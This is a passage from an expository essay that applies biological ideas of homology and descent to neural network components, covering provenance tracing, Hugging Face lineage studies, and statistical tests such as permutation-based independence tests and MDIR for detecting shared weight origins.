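Psychologists have a further problem, because they define abilities such as memory by function, and homology was supposed to be independent of function. The same problem arises when people describe components of AI systems by their function, as with "the part that detects faces". Krickel and Goddu discuss two earlier attempts to define cognitive homology and then offer their own.

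Claudia García proposed in 2010 that two cognitive systems are homologous if they perform the same function and have a common ancestor. One sign of a shared function is that both systems occupy the same position in larger systems that also share a function. Krickel and Goddu object that this leads to a regress, because the functions of the larger systems depend on their positions in still larger ones. They add that all animals share an ancestor, so homology must also require that the ancestor had the system.

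Vincent Bergeron proposed in 2021 to start from homologous brain structures and ask what basic contribution each one makes, whatever an animal uses it for. A forelimb works much the same way whether the animal runs or swims. Bergeron suggests that the amygdala, for example, detects what is relevant. Krickel and Goddu reply that the amygdala also helps strengthen memories, and that a description broad enough to cover all its activities would also apply to many other brain structures.

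Their own view is that two cognitive abilities are the same if and only if the same character identity mechanism produces both. For abilities, this mechanism includes learning and the animal's surroundings as well as its brain. Their example is memory for particular events. People can't remember their first few years, and there is evidence of something similar in monkeys and rodents. Arthur Glenberg and Justin Hayes suggest that an infant has to move about by itself before the brain cells that represent places can adjust to its environment, and that memory for events depends on these cells. If so, the same developmental mechanism could produce this kind of memory in several species.

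Krickel and Goddu present this as a proof of concept and acknowledge large gaps. They say that moving about is probably necessary for such memory but not sufficient, and that other abilities probably need it too. The second gap is more damaging, because a mechanism that several abilities share can't be used to tell them apart.

### Extending the debate to neural networks

*Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (Kist, 2026) applies the biologists' terms directly to AI architectures, but not to trained weights. In Kist's scheme, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are homologues, because they are image networks of the same design but different depth. Convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture, and vision transformers are analogues, because they perform the same task with very different designs. Kist proposes measuring how similar architectures are and arranging them in a family tree.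 He calls the comparisons "conceptual rather than literal". Both reviewers approved the article with reservations.

Kist's use of "homologue" differs from the biologists' in two ways. First, he reserves the word for networks with similar structure and similar performance, and puts those with similar structure but different performance in a separate group. Owen's definition allowed for any difference of function, and the bat's wing and the whale's flipper would probably fall into Kist's separate group. Second, Kist's family tree would show resemblance, which is only evidence of descent. E1 and E4 would sit side by side in it because they have the same architecture, although neither inherited any weights from the other.

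None of the biological works above discusses artificial networks, so applying their criteria to trained components is an inference. However, Wagner wrote in 2007 that the concept of homology applies to anything that forms a lineage, and weights that people copy and then change do form one. Ereshefsky suggests, more speculatively, that the concept may apply to cultural products such as scientific theories. The distinction between characters and states also fits trained components well. E1's encoder is the character, and its weights before and after training on medical scans are two of its states.

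The developmental account is harder to transfer, because "mechanism" can mean two things. A developmental mechanism builds a part. In a neural network, training does this, so the closest equivalent would be to ask whether the same kind of training produced both components. Krickel and Goddu's version, which includes learning, also suggests this reading. But people who study networks usually want to know the finished component's mechanism, meaning the internal parts, operations and connections that produce its effect. In an animal, the equivalent is how a wing flaps, not how it grew. In networks, as in animals, two components can share the first kind of mechanism without sharing the second, because similar training may lead to different finished mechanisms.

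| Encoder | Descent from E1 | Training | Mechanism compared with E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | exact copy | E1's own | the same, because the weights are equal |
| E3 | copy with later changes | E1's own, then medical scans | needs checking |
| E4 | none | same data and method as E1 | needs checking |
| E5 | none | imitation of E1's outputs | needs checking |

Copying also differs from biological reproduction, most obviously because a copied encoder doesn't have to develop again. Its weights pass from one file to the next with no gap between generations, so one of the objections to the historical account has less force for AI components.

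### What descent explains about a component

Descent explains details that a component's task doesn't determine, such as the order of the units in a hidden layer. Independent training would almost never reproduce that order, so if two large layers have the same units in the same order, copying is the likely reason. Ereshefsky explains the bat's single pair of wings in the same way, by tracing a shared feature with no special value for the task to a common source.

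Inherited defects are less straightforward, because a fault such as E1's with wheelchairs may come from the training photographs, which E4 shares. An auditor can look for mistakes that E1 and E3 both make but E4 doesn't. These are better evidence of inheritance, especially if they are odd, such as labelling one particular wheelchair as a pram. They aren't conclusive, because E4's different random start could also explain the difference.

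Two encoders with the same ancestor and the same training material may still differ if they were trained in a different order, because later training can weaken what earlier training produced. Suppose two companies copy E1 and train it further on the same medical scans and satellite pictures, but one begins with the scans and the other with the pictures. To explain a difference between the resulting encoders, one would need to know the order of training, as Carroll needs the later gene duplications to explain the number of insect wings.

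But descent is a poor guide to what a component does now. A developer could copy a layer that detects edges and train it until it does something else. It would still descend from the original layer, just as the small vibrating organs a mosquito uses for balance descend from hind wings. Even if the network as a whole still detects edges, a different layer may now perform that function, which would be a case of hierarchical disconnect. The historical account allows for both changes, but someone who knows only the lineage can't tell whether either has happened.

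### What a shared mechanism predicts

If two components have the same mechanism, changing corresponding parts should have corresponding effects. Equal outputs don't justify this prediction. In the network P from the previous section, the first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and it alone produces the output of 24 for an input of 4. Suppose a network R is the same as P, except that it replaces this unit with two units that each have an incoming weight of 2 and have outgoing weights of 1 and 2. For an input of 4, R's output is 1 × 8 + 2 × 8 = 24. P and R give the same output for every input because the outgoing weights of R's two units add up to 3, the outgoing weight of the unit they replace.

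If an engineer switches off P's first unit, the output for an input of 4 falls from 24 to 0. If she switches off one of the two units that replace it in R, the output falls only to 16 or 8, depending on which unit she chooses. The network Q has P's units in the opposite order, so switching off the matching unit has the same effect as in P. P and Q therefore have the same mechanism, while P and R are at first sight only analogues in Owen's sense. The engineer can make these predictions without knowing whether anyone copied weights.

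Whether two components share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. If the engineer treats R's two units as a single part and switches off both, the output falls to 0, as in P. P and R share a mechanism at that coarser level but not at the level of single units. A claim that two components share a mechanism should therefore specify which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

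Otsuka's causal graphs don't remove the need for this choice. If a graph has a point for each unit and an arrow for each connection, all networks of one architecture have the same graph, whatever their weights. In Kist's example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output can detect whether both inputs are on, at least one is, or exactly one is, depending only on its weights. To draw an informative graph, researchers first have to find larger things, such as features, to use as points, and then draw arrows only where one has a real effect on another.

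Krickel and Goddu's criticism of Bergeron applies here too. Two attention heads may both "move information from earlier words to later ones", but most other heads in a language model do the same, so the description supports few predictions. A description that specified every weight would apply only to exact copies. A useful description has to be specific enough for researchers to predict the effect of changing a part, and general enough to cover more than one network.

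### Should the purpose decide?

Pluralists hold that there are several legitimate kinds of sameness, and that the right one depends on the question. In *Homology in Comparative, Molecular, and Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, Brigandt (2003) argues that the concept of homology diversified as it spread from comparative anatomy to other fields. In *Character individuation*, DiFrisco (2025) distinguishes three broad ways of picking out the parts of organisms (by function, by description and by development) and asks which scientific role each one suits.

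*On the hodological criterion for homology* defends a related view, that the criterion should suit the level at which people define the part. Its example is a region of the bird brain that some researchers match to part of the mammalian cortex and others to the amygdala and nearby structures. The paper argues that the region's connections should decide the matter, because a brain region's place in the wider circuits defines it at that level. Similar patterns of gene activity in the embryo would then show that those patterns are homologous, rather than the brain regions.

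One objection to pluralism is that it gives up on a single answer. If homology means one thing to an anatomist and another to a geneticist, they may think they have explained the same fact when they haven't. DiFrisco raises this objection in *Toward a theory of homology* (2023), which examines how the genes and processes behind a body part can drift over time while the part stays much the same. He argues for a single definition based on ancestry, under which different kinds of explanation can all help explain homology, and says this unites them better than pluralism does.

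In practice, a company could also try to use whichever sense of "same component" suits it. To avoid the terms of a licence, it could say that fine-tuning has changed the mechanism of its encoder and so made it a new component. To reassure customers, it could say that the encoder is the same trusted component because it descends from the earlier one. Both statements could be true, each in its own sense, but under pluralism the relevant sense depends on the question being asked, not on the company's preference. If the licence applies to everything derived from the original weights, descent is what matters. If customers want to know whether earlier safety tests still hold, they need evidence about how the encoder works now. Pluralism has no general way to decide which question should matter when a law or contract doesn't specify one.

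DiFrisco's proposal is more persuasive for animals than for AI components. Among animals, as Ereshefsky argues, analogues vary more than the homologues among them, so shared ancestry usually predicts detailed similarities. Developers can weaken this connection by training two networks with the same design on similar data. Neither of the two GPT-2 models mentioned earlier descends from the other, yet they reportedly share a circuit that the Pythia models lack. If components were defined by ancestry alone, all these circuits would be mere analogues, and the definition would not capture the difference that matters most to someone who wants to apply an explanation of one model to another. Defining components by mechanism alone could separate E3 from E1 after a round of fine-tuning, even though copying explains faults and arbitrary details that they share.

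For AI components, it is better to make separate claims about descent and mechanism than to use one word for both. Either claim can be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

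## Allowing for the differences between copying and biological descent

Biologists infer family trees from the features species share, and they use the number of differences between two species to estimate how long ago their lines separated. These methods rest on assumptions about inheritance that hold fairly well for animals but often fail for AI components, so anyone applying them to AI needs to know how copying a file of weights differs from having offspring.

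### Copying a finished part

A copied encoder is already trained, whereas an animal inherits DNA and has to grow its own limbs. The encoder's weights are both what gets copied and what processes the input, so someone tracing a component can compare the working parts directly. She lacks the evidence that anatomists get from embryos, although checkpoints from the middle of E1's training are a partial substitute if the company kept them.

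Most animals also set aside early in life the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so building muscle through exercise has no effect on the offspring's DNA. Training, by contrast, changes the same weights that developers later copy, so whatever E3 learned from medical scans passes to every copy of E3. If an auditor finds a fault in a distant descendant of E1, the fault may have arisen in any round of training between the two, and she has to test the intermediate versions to find out which.

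Plants separate their reproductive cells from the rest of the body less strictly than animals do. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) describes an old oak whose branches have grown separately for hundreds of years. Each branch produces its own pollen and seeds, so a mutation at the growing tip of one branch can reach the next generation.

Copying a file can also be exact, which copying DNA almost never is. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new single-letter changes each time a human cell divides. Two cells that are each 40 divisions away from a common ancestor would differ in about 144 places, whereas a file can go through 40 rounds of copying unchanged. Exact copying makes a copy easy to recognise but leaves no evidence of the steps in between. If five companies pass E1 along unchanged, the last company's weights contain no trace of the other four. Biologists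 reconstruct the order of events from accumulated mutations. Without such changes, an investigator needs outside records such as upload dates.

Learning from a model's outputs is much less exact. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) models a learner that receives *n* samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies in them. If the parent produces an item once in 1,000 outputs, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 samples contains it, in which case the learner loses it. Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ. On average, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, so with 200 samples about 61% of it remains after 100 generations. Population geneticists use the same equation for the chance loss of gene variants in small populations.

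Real networks departed from this model in both directions. Gilestro's sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, while an image network concentrated on the most common ones. Either way, E5's lack of E1's rare habits is weak evidence that E5 did not learn from E1.

### Old versions, transplanted parts and several parents

The common ancestor of bats and whales is extinct, so biologists have to infer what its forelimbs were like. If a company has kept E1, an auditor can run it and see whether it already had a fault. But because old checkpoints remain usable, release dates are as poor a guide to descent as version numbers.

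A developer can also merge a model with its own ancestor. Gilestro compares this to a seed bank, in which old seeds germinate and breed with later generations. In his experiment with six generations of models, merging a model with its own ancestor gave better results than merging it with a contemporary in every repetition. If someone merges E3 with E1, then E1 is both a parent and a grandparent of the result. There may therefore be more than one correct count of the generations between two models.

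Developers can move part of one system into another, as when E1's encoder goes into system B. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from unrelated bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer, so two genes in one bacterium can have different family trees. Mitochondria, which release energy in the cells of animals and plants, are an even closer parallel. According to Godfrey-Smith, they descend from free-living bacteria that entered other cells between 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago, and they still multiply on their own schedule.

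Godfrey-Smith also describes the champagne grape Pinot meunier, which growers have propagated from cuttings for centuries. It has a mutation in its outermost layer of cells, and every cutting preserves the separate layers. A cell in that layer of a French vine is more closely related to cells in the same layer of a New Zealand vine than to the cell beneath it. Likewise, if two systems share an encoder but have different language models, each copy of the encoder has its closest relative in the other system.

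Merging by averaging gives a component several parents and mixes them in every weight, whereas a child receives each copy of a gene from one parent or the other. Before biologists understood genes, many thought that heredity also averaged the parents. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that a rare useful variation would then halve at each cross and soon disappear. Suppose fine-tuning raised one of E3's weights by 0.8, and a developer averages E3 with three relatives in which that weight has not changed. The merged model keeps an increase of 0.2, and a second merge of the same kind leaves 0.05. A faint trace of E3 may therefore indicate recent descent through a merge rather than distant descent.

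Gilestro found that merging models so that each parent keeps its strongest contribution preserves what averaging loses, and language models merged this way outperformed every parent. He also reports that models lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions, but not when they have merely drifted apart. Biologists often treat two populations that can't interbreed as separate species. A failed merge is weaker evidence that two models are separate, because models with a recent common ancestor may have learned conflicting conventions.

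### Which copies count as offspring

Philosophers of biology disagree about what makes one thing the offspring of another, so whether a copied model counts as offspring depends on the account. Richard Dawkins introduced the idea of a replicator, which he defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". In "Individuality and Selection" (1980), David Hull defined it more precisely as an entity that passes on its structure directly. He contrasted it with an interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and so affects which replicators spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* quotes his definition of natural selection, in which the success or failure of interactors determines which replicators persist. In animals, genes are the usual replicators and organisms the usual interactors.

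For E1, the stored weights would be the replicator and the running encoder the interactor, because developers copy the file if the encoder performs well. E2 is clearly offspring. E3 is offspring if training left enough of E1's structure in place, and E5 isn't because it received no weights. How much is enough depends on how finely one describes the structure, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) raises for replicators in general. For example, a quantized model's weights may match the original's to two decimal places and differ at the sixth.

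In *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, Griesemer (2000) argues that reproduction requires material overlap, not just similarity. Some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent. Half of a torn canvas overlaps materially with the original painting, but a photocopy does not. The transferred parts must also give the offspring the capacity to develop, by which Griesemer means to become able to reproduce. Copying E1's file transfers no matter from one disk to the other, so none of the later encoders is E1's offspring in this sense.

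Griesemer points out that a photocopier has to carry the whole pattern, because the original contributes no material to the copy, and that copying therefore depends on a complicated environment. Weights similarly depend on software that rebuilds the architecture and prepares the inputs. If system B's software supplies the colours of a picture in a different order, an exact copy of E1 may make errors that E1 never made. An investigator should check the software before concluding that someone has altered the weights.

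Godfrey-Smith objects that requiring material overlap excludes retroviruses such as HIV. An infected cell builds new virus particles from its own materials, yet these viruses plainly have parents and evolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replied in 2014 that Godfrey-Smith had overinterpreted the requirement, and that the main idea is that parents cause their offspring. On that weaker reading, there is a good case for counting E2 and E3 as E1's offspring.

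In Godfrey-Smith's account, reproduction means making a new individual, caused mainly by particular earlier individuals of broadly the same kind. He distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, use their own machinery. Collective reproducers have parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, rely on something else to reproduce them. Weights fit the scaffolded category because developers and computers copy them.

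Godfrey-Smith also accepts borderline cases. Hundreds of aspen trees can grow from one root system, and biologists disagree about whether this is reproduction or the growth of one large individual. The same doubt arises if a company trains E1 further and overwrites the old file, which looks more like growth than producing E3 alongside E1 does. Distillation resembles another of his borderline cases, the prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold. A prion determines their shape but doesn't create them, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it very doubtful that this is reproduction. Distillation likewise uses E1's outputs to change a network that already existed with random weights.

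Ruth Millikan developed an account of copying to explain what functions are. In *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014) she says, speaking roughly, that a thing's function is what its copied predecessors did that helped cause further copying. According to her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a copy reproduces an original in some respect if they share a property and the copy would have differed accordingly if the original had been different. Things that get the same character by copying the same model form a reproductively established family. Hearts aren't copied directly from hearts, so they form a higher-order family, whose members are produced by copied genes that have the function of producing them.

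By this test, E2 reproduces all of E1's weights, and E3 reproduces whatever still depends on them. E5 reproduces some of E1's outputs, because it would have learned different answers if those outputs had been different. E4 may have a copied architecture, but nothing in it depends on what E1 learned.

| Account | E2, exact copy | E3, fine-tuned copy | E5, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | offspring | offspring if enough structure remains | not offspring |
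| Griesemer, requiring material overlap | not offspring | not offspring | not offspring |
| Godfrey-Smith | scaffolded offspring | scaffolded offspring, or growth if it replaces E1 | doubtful |
| Millikan | copy of all the weights | copy in the respects that still depend on E1 | copy of outputs only |

Some writers on AI define reproduction more broadly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as reproduction. This definition suits the paper's argument that natural selection operates among models, since successful behaviour can spread by any of these routes, but it is too broad for finding copied weights. Millikan's account is the most useful for tracing components because it requires the investigator to say what was copied.

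People may not call a copy by the same name as the original. In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen discusses Millikan's view that a car exactly like a 1969 Plymouth Valiant, but not copied from Chrysler's plan, is not a Valiant. Matthen adds that an exact Brazilian knock-off copied from a real Valiant would not be a Valiant either, because the brand also matters. Similarly, a company may refuse its product name to an exact copy of its model, but the copy's weights still came from that model.

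### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Mutations in animals arise whether or not they will be useful, whereas developers usually change a model for a reason, and many developers share the same reasons. Laufer and colleagues looked for the effects of this difference in their survey of Hugging Face. They treated each model's metadata, which includes structured labels for its licence, language and task, as a rough equivalent of DNA.

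To compare two models, they counted the words and word pairs in each model's metadata, gave more weight to terms that few models use, and scored how closely the two weighted lists matched on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the analysis with unweighted counts and with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They also applied all three measures to the model cards. The general pattern was the same each time.

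Laufer and colleagues compared only models linked by fine-tuning. They left out merges so that each model had at most one parent, and adapters and quantized versions because these seldom have descendants. They sampled pairs of relatives because there were too many to compare them all. A model with 500 fine-tuned children has 124,750 pairs of siblings among those children, and the whole site had about 120 million sibling pairs. The most popular parents therefore strongly influence the results for siblings.

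Besides the general resemblance within families, they found that siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Parents and children were more alike than grandparents and grandchildren, who were more alike than models three generations apart. Being in the same generation generally mattered more than being close in the tree, although in one arrangement of four relatives a parent and child were more alike than two siblings. Uncles and nephews, which are also one generation apart, were less alike than parents and children.

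Random mutation in an asexual species would instead make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of two offspring has 10 of them changed at random. Each offspring shares 90 traits with the parent, but the two share only about 81 with each other. If both have the same 10 changes, they share all 100 traits with each other and still only 90 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues infer that changes to models are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

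Changes in particular labels support this. The task label differed in 23% of parent–child links, and 95% of these changes followed a single ordering of tasks. Similarly, 84% of licence changes followed a single ordering of licences. Fine-tuned models tended to list fewer languages than their parents and drifted strongly towards English. Their cards were about half as long, and roughly 30% of derivative models had cards marked as automatically generated.

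Automatic label generation may be a simpler explanation for some of the resemblance between siblings. Two developers who use the same training program may publish nearly identical labels even if they train their models for different purposes. One Hugging Face label also identifies the model's parent. If the comparison included that label, siblings shared a rare term that their parent lacked, and rare terms carried extra weight.

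None of these results measures similarity of weights. A developer can change a licence label without changing any weights, or retrain a model for a long time and leave every label as it was. E1 and E4 could have identical metadata and share no ancestry. The weights of siblings may even show the opposite pattern to their labels. If two developers move E1's weights by equal distances in unrelated directions, the resulting models are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from E1. Laufer and colleagues also note that they relied on recorded links, so they treated Qwen models of different sizes as separate families when each appeared as its own base model.

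### Where biological methods still work

Family trees remain useful when developers fine-tune one model at a time, as does the biologists' practice of grouping species by shared derived traits. These are new features that arose in a common ancestor and passed to its descendants. Suppose ten encoders descend from E1, and four of them label a hospital bed as a sofa. If E1 labels the bed correctly, the four may share a later ancestor in which the mistake arose. If E1 makes the same mistake, the mistake can't be used to identify groups within the family, because all ten could have inherited it and six later lost it.

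Biologists usually have to infer which form of a trait is older from more distant relatives, but the auditor can test E1 itself. Her greater difficulty, as with E1's fault with wheelchairs, is that shared training data could have produced the same mistake in all four encoders separately.

Estimating dates from the number of differences works much less well. Since the 1960s, biologists have used the "molecular clock", which assumes that some parts of DNA accumulate changes at a roughly steady rate. The rate varies between lineages, so researchers have to correct for this. Weights have no natural rate of change. Quantization can alter almost every stored number in one short step, while a frozen model may stay the same for years. The size of a change depends on what the developer did, so it can't be used to work out how much time has passed or how many rounds of training took place.

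A strictly branching tree can also mislead. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the first has exactly one parent, and that no intermediate model is missing. Suppose a company fine-tunes E1 into a private model, and then fine-tunes that model into a public one. An investigator who has only E1 and the public model may identify E1 as the parent, when it is the grandparent. She could then overlook licence terms that apply to the private model.

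Merges and transplanted parts require a network instead of a tree. A directed acyclic graph is suitable because its arrows run from parents to children and no path leads back to its starting point. A merged model has several arrows pointing to it. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but they suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network. An investigator would then learn very little about two models from knowing that they belong to the same network. The investigator would need to know which component each arrow stands for, and whether it records an exact copy, further training or a merge.

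## Testing whether two sets of weights have a common origin

Two sets of weights have a common origin if both came from the same starting weights through copying and training. Researchers call this relation weight homology. To check for it, an investigator should look for an exact match first and use statistics only if there isn't one.

### Hashes and signed records

If two weight files have the same hash, they need no further testing for a common origin. Different hashes show very little, because converting a model to another storage format can change the hash without changing any weights. The hash also depends on the labels in the file and the order in which the layers are stored. An investigator can avoid this problem by loading both files and hashing the numbers in each layer separately. This also reveals layers that a developer froze while training the rest, but it doesn't help after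 quantization, which changes almost every number.

Signed records can fill some of the gap. A digital signature links a hash to the holder of a secret key, and anyone can check it. If the maker of E3 signs a statement that E3 came from the file with E1's hash, the signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) makes a similar point about model cards and training logs, which are only as reliable as the people who write them. A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights, but only before releasing the model. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey by Nils Lukas and colleagues, who found no watermark that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning.

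Most public models come with no signed record or watermark, so the investigator usually has to compare the weights themselves.

### Why useless details are the best evidence

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin warned that the features most important to an animal's way of life are nearly worthless for classifying it. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, but any fast swimmer needs one, so the resemblance is weak evidence about their ancestry. Humans have a tailbone but no tail, which would be a strange coincidence if they didn't share an ancestor with monkeys.

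The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this idea Darwin's principle in *Did Darwin Write the Origin Backwards?* (2011). He explains that a shared trait is strong evidence of common ancestry if it is much more probable given common ancestry than given separate origins.

The same comparison works for weights. Suppose that nine in ten well-trained image encoders have units that detect edges. Finding such units in both E1 and another encoder favours a common origin by a factor of 10/9 at most. A matching order of hidden units is far stronger evidence, because the order has no effect on the output. With only ten units, separate training would produce the same order once in 3,628,800 times.

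A detail set by the random start is useful for this test only if it survives training. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the network's errors. A change along a function-preserving symmetry leaves the network's outputs the same, so it can't reduce the errors, and training doesn't push the weights in that direction. Suppose a network starts with two random weights, 3 and 4, and its error depends only on the sum of their squares. Gradient descent, the basic training method, multiplies both weights by the same factor at each step. Depending on the training data, they might shrink to 1.5 and 2, but the second would still be a third larger than the first, as it was at the random start.

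Most language model developers train with Adam, a method that scales the step for each weight separately. Adam's first step would move both weights by the same amount, for example from 3 and 4 to 2.9 and 3.9, which would change their ratio from 1.333 to 1.345. Arbitrary continuous details such as this ratio can therefore drift under Adam.

The order of the units is a safer basis for the test, because training with Adam leaves that order as random as it was at the start. If Adam moves weights of 3 and 4 to 2.9 and 3.9, it would move weights of 4 and 3 to 3.9 and 2.9.

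### Comparing a model with shuffled copies

In *Model Provenance via Model DNA*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of a homologous model, as one trained from another model's weights with the same architecture. They found that the obvious test, measuring the distance between the two sets of weights, didn't work well in practice. How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights depends on how sharply its errors rise when the weights change, which an investigator doesn't know.

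*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard for judging the distance between two models' weights. The test shuffles the hidden units of one model, which doesn't change the function it computes, and measures the shuffled copy's distance from the other model. It repeats this with many random orders. If the two models have separate origins, the original order is just another random order, so with 99 shuffled copies, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest to the other model.

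This probability is exact if the shuffled model's training treated all its hidden units alike, as gradient descent and Adam both do. The test requires no assumptions about the other model, so a developer can rely on a positive result without trusting that model's maker.

With 99 copies, the probability can't fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version that needs no copies. It pairs the units in a layer of one model with the most similar units in the same layer of the other. If the models have a common origin, each unit usually pairs with the one in the same position. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows this pattern, and the researchers combine the results from all the layers.

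Among the 210 pairs formed from 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, the tests correctly identified all 69 that had a common origin. One of the models, Llemma, is Llama 2 with further training on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. Even after this training, the probability of so close a match between the two by chance was below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

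Zhu and colleagues also trained a pair of language models that correspond to E1 and E4, although these two also received their data in different orders. They ran four tests at four points in training. The 16 resulting probabilities ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, and only one was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. Shared data created no false sign of a common origin. However, the last comparison came after 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 2's training, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out a resemblance that appears later.

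Someone can hide a copy from these tests by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues devised another test for such cases. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any shuffle has to move both sets together. The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the models have a common origin, the pairings agree even after a shuffle.

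This version doesn't give exact probabilities, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as exact probabilities would be. The researchers also tried a harsher way of disguising a common origin. They replaced one of the 32 hidden layers in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate it. They did this for each layer in turn, and the test detected the common origin every time.

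### Matching two vocabularies

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) starts instead from a language model's embedding table, which has a row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The *d* columns are channels that run through the whole network, and their numbering is as arbitrary as the order of the hidden units. The paper's method, MDIR, looks for a match between the channels of two models.

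MDIR begins by keeping only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Each remaining row then stands for the same token in both tables.

MDIR next finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other. It multiplies the two tables to get a *d*-by-*d* matrix, uses polar decomposition to split this matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a stretch, and keeps the rotation. If two models with separate origins have learned similar relations between words, some rotation will fit them fairly well, but it will look random because each model's channels started in random directions. If the models have a common origin, the rotation should be close to a renumbering of the channels.

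MDIR then looks for the best renumbering, or permutation, of the channels. It pairs each channel of one model with one channel of the other so that the corresponding entries in the rotation matrix have the largest possible sum. This sum is *T*, the trace after alignment. In a perfect match, every chosen entry is 1 and *T* equals *d*.

Finally, MDIR estimates how probable such a match would be if the models had separate origins:

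*p* ≈ *d*! × exp(−*T*²/2)

For a random rotation and one renumbering chosen in advance, the probability of a sum of at least *T* is roughly exp(−*T*²/2), whatever the number of channels. This is multiplied by *d*! because MDIR picked the best of *d*! renumberings. If the resulting estimate is above 1, there is no evidence of a common origin. With only two channels, even a perfect match is weak evidence, because *T* = 2 gives 2 × exp(−2), or about 0.27.

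Llama-2-7B has 4,096 channels, and 4,096! is about exp(29,979). The estimate therefore falls below 1 only if *T*²/2 exceeds 29,979, which requires a *T* of about 245 out of a maximum of 4,096. This threshold is higher than it looks, because even a random rotation has a *T* of more than 200 under the best of so many renumberings. Near the threshold, the estimate falls very quickly, from about 3.7 million at *T* = 244.8 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at *T* = 245. Zhang and Goldstein give 40% of the maximum as an example for models with a common origin. At that value, the estimate for a model of this size would be about 10 to the power of −570,000.

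Zhang and Goldstein overstate the accuracy of such numbers. The formula leaves out a constant and assumes that the rotation between unrelated models is completely random. They prove that the rotation is random for an embedding table of fresh random numbers. For trained models, they argue that training doesn't rotate the channels, which holds for gradient descent but only approximately for Adam. They acknowledge this weakness and point to strong results for models trained with a variant of Adam. The chance that someone has mislabelled a file is far greater than any of these estimates, so beyond a certain point a smaller estimate is no more informative.

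The experiments are better evidence that the method works. In one, the researchers discarded the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, and trained a new one from zeros for a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, there was no significant match with the original model. After 3.28 billion, 828 of the 896 channels matched, and after 4.82 billion all of them did. The channels came to match because the rest of the network kept its inherited numbering, which the new table had to fit.

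In another experiment, adding random noise as large as the weights themselves to the embedding tables of two models reduced their scores on a multiple-choice test almost to the level of guessing, but *T* stayed above 99% of its maximum. Someone who tried to hide a copy this way would therefore ruin the model before *T* fell far enough to conceal the copying.

Zhang and Goldstein also compared MDIR with four other methods on LeaFBench, a collection of language models with known relationships. The following table shows their results for the best three of those four. AUC is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair.

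| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | internal activity on sample inputs | 89.2% | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 99.2% | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| PDF | spread of the weights in each layer | 99.6% | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | channels of the embedding tables | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

In a comparison run by its inventors, MDIR was less than one percentage point more accurate than HuRef and PDF. Its more distinctive advantage is that they set its threshold from theory instead of tuning it on pairs of models already known to be related or unrelated.

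### What counts as a common origin

Zhang and Goldstein define two models as having a common origin if they began with the same random weights, regardless of whether they were trained on the same data. To check whether MDIR follows this definition, they trained four small language models, one for each combination of two sets of starting weights and two datasets. MDIR matched the models that shared starting weights and found no significant match between models with different starting weights. Some patterns in the attention layers were similar even when the starting weights differed, so shared data may leave some traces in the weights.

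Programs generate random starting weights from a number called a seed. Two companies that use the same public training program and architecture might both leave the seed at its default value and get identical starting weights. A test would then correctly report a common origin under this definition, although neither company had copied anything the other had trained. In a dispute, an investigator should ask how each company set its seed before treating a positive result as evidence of copying.

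### Two methods from August 2026

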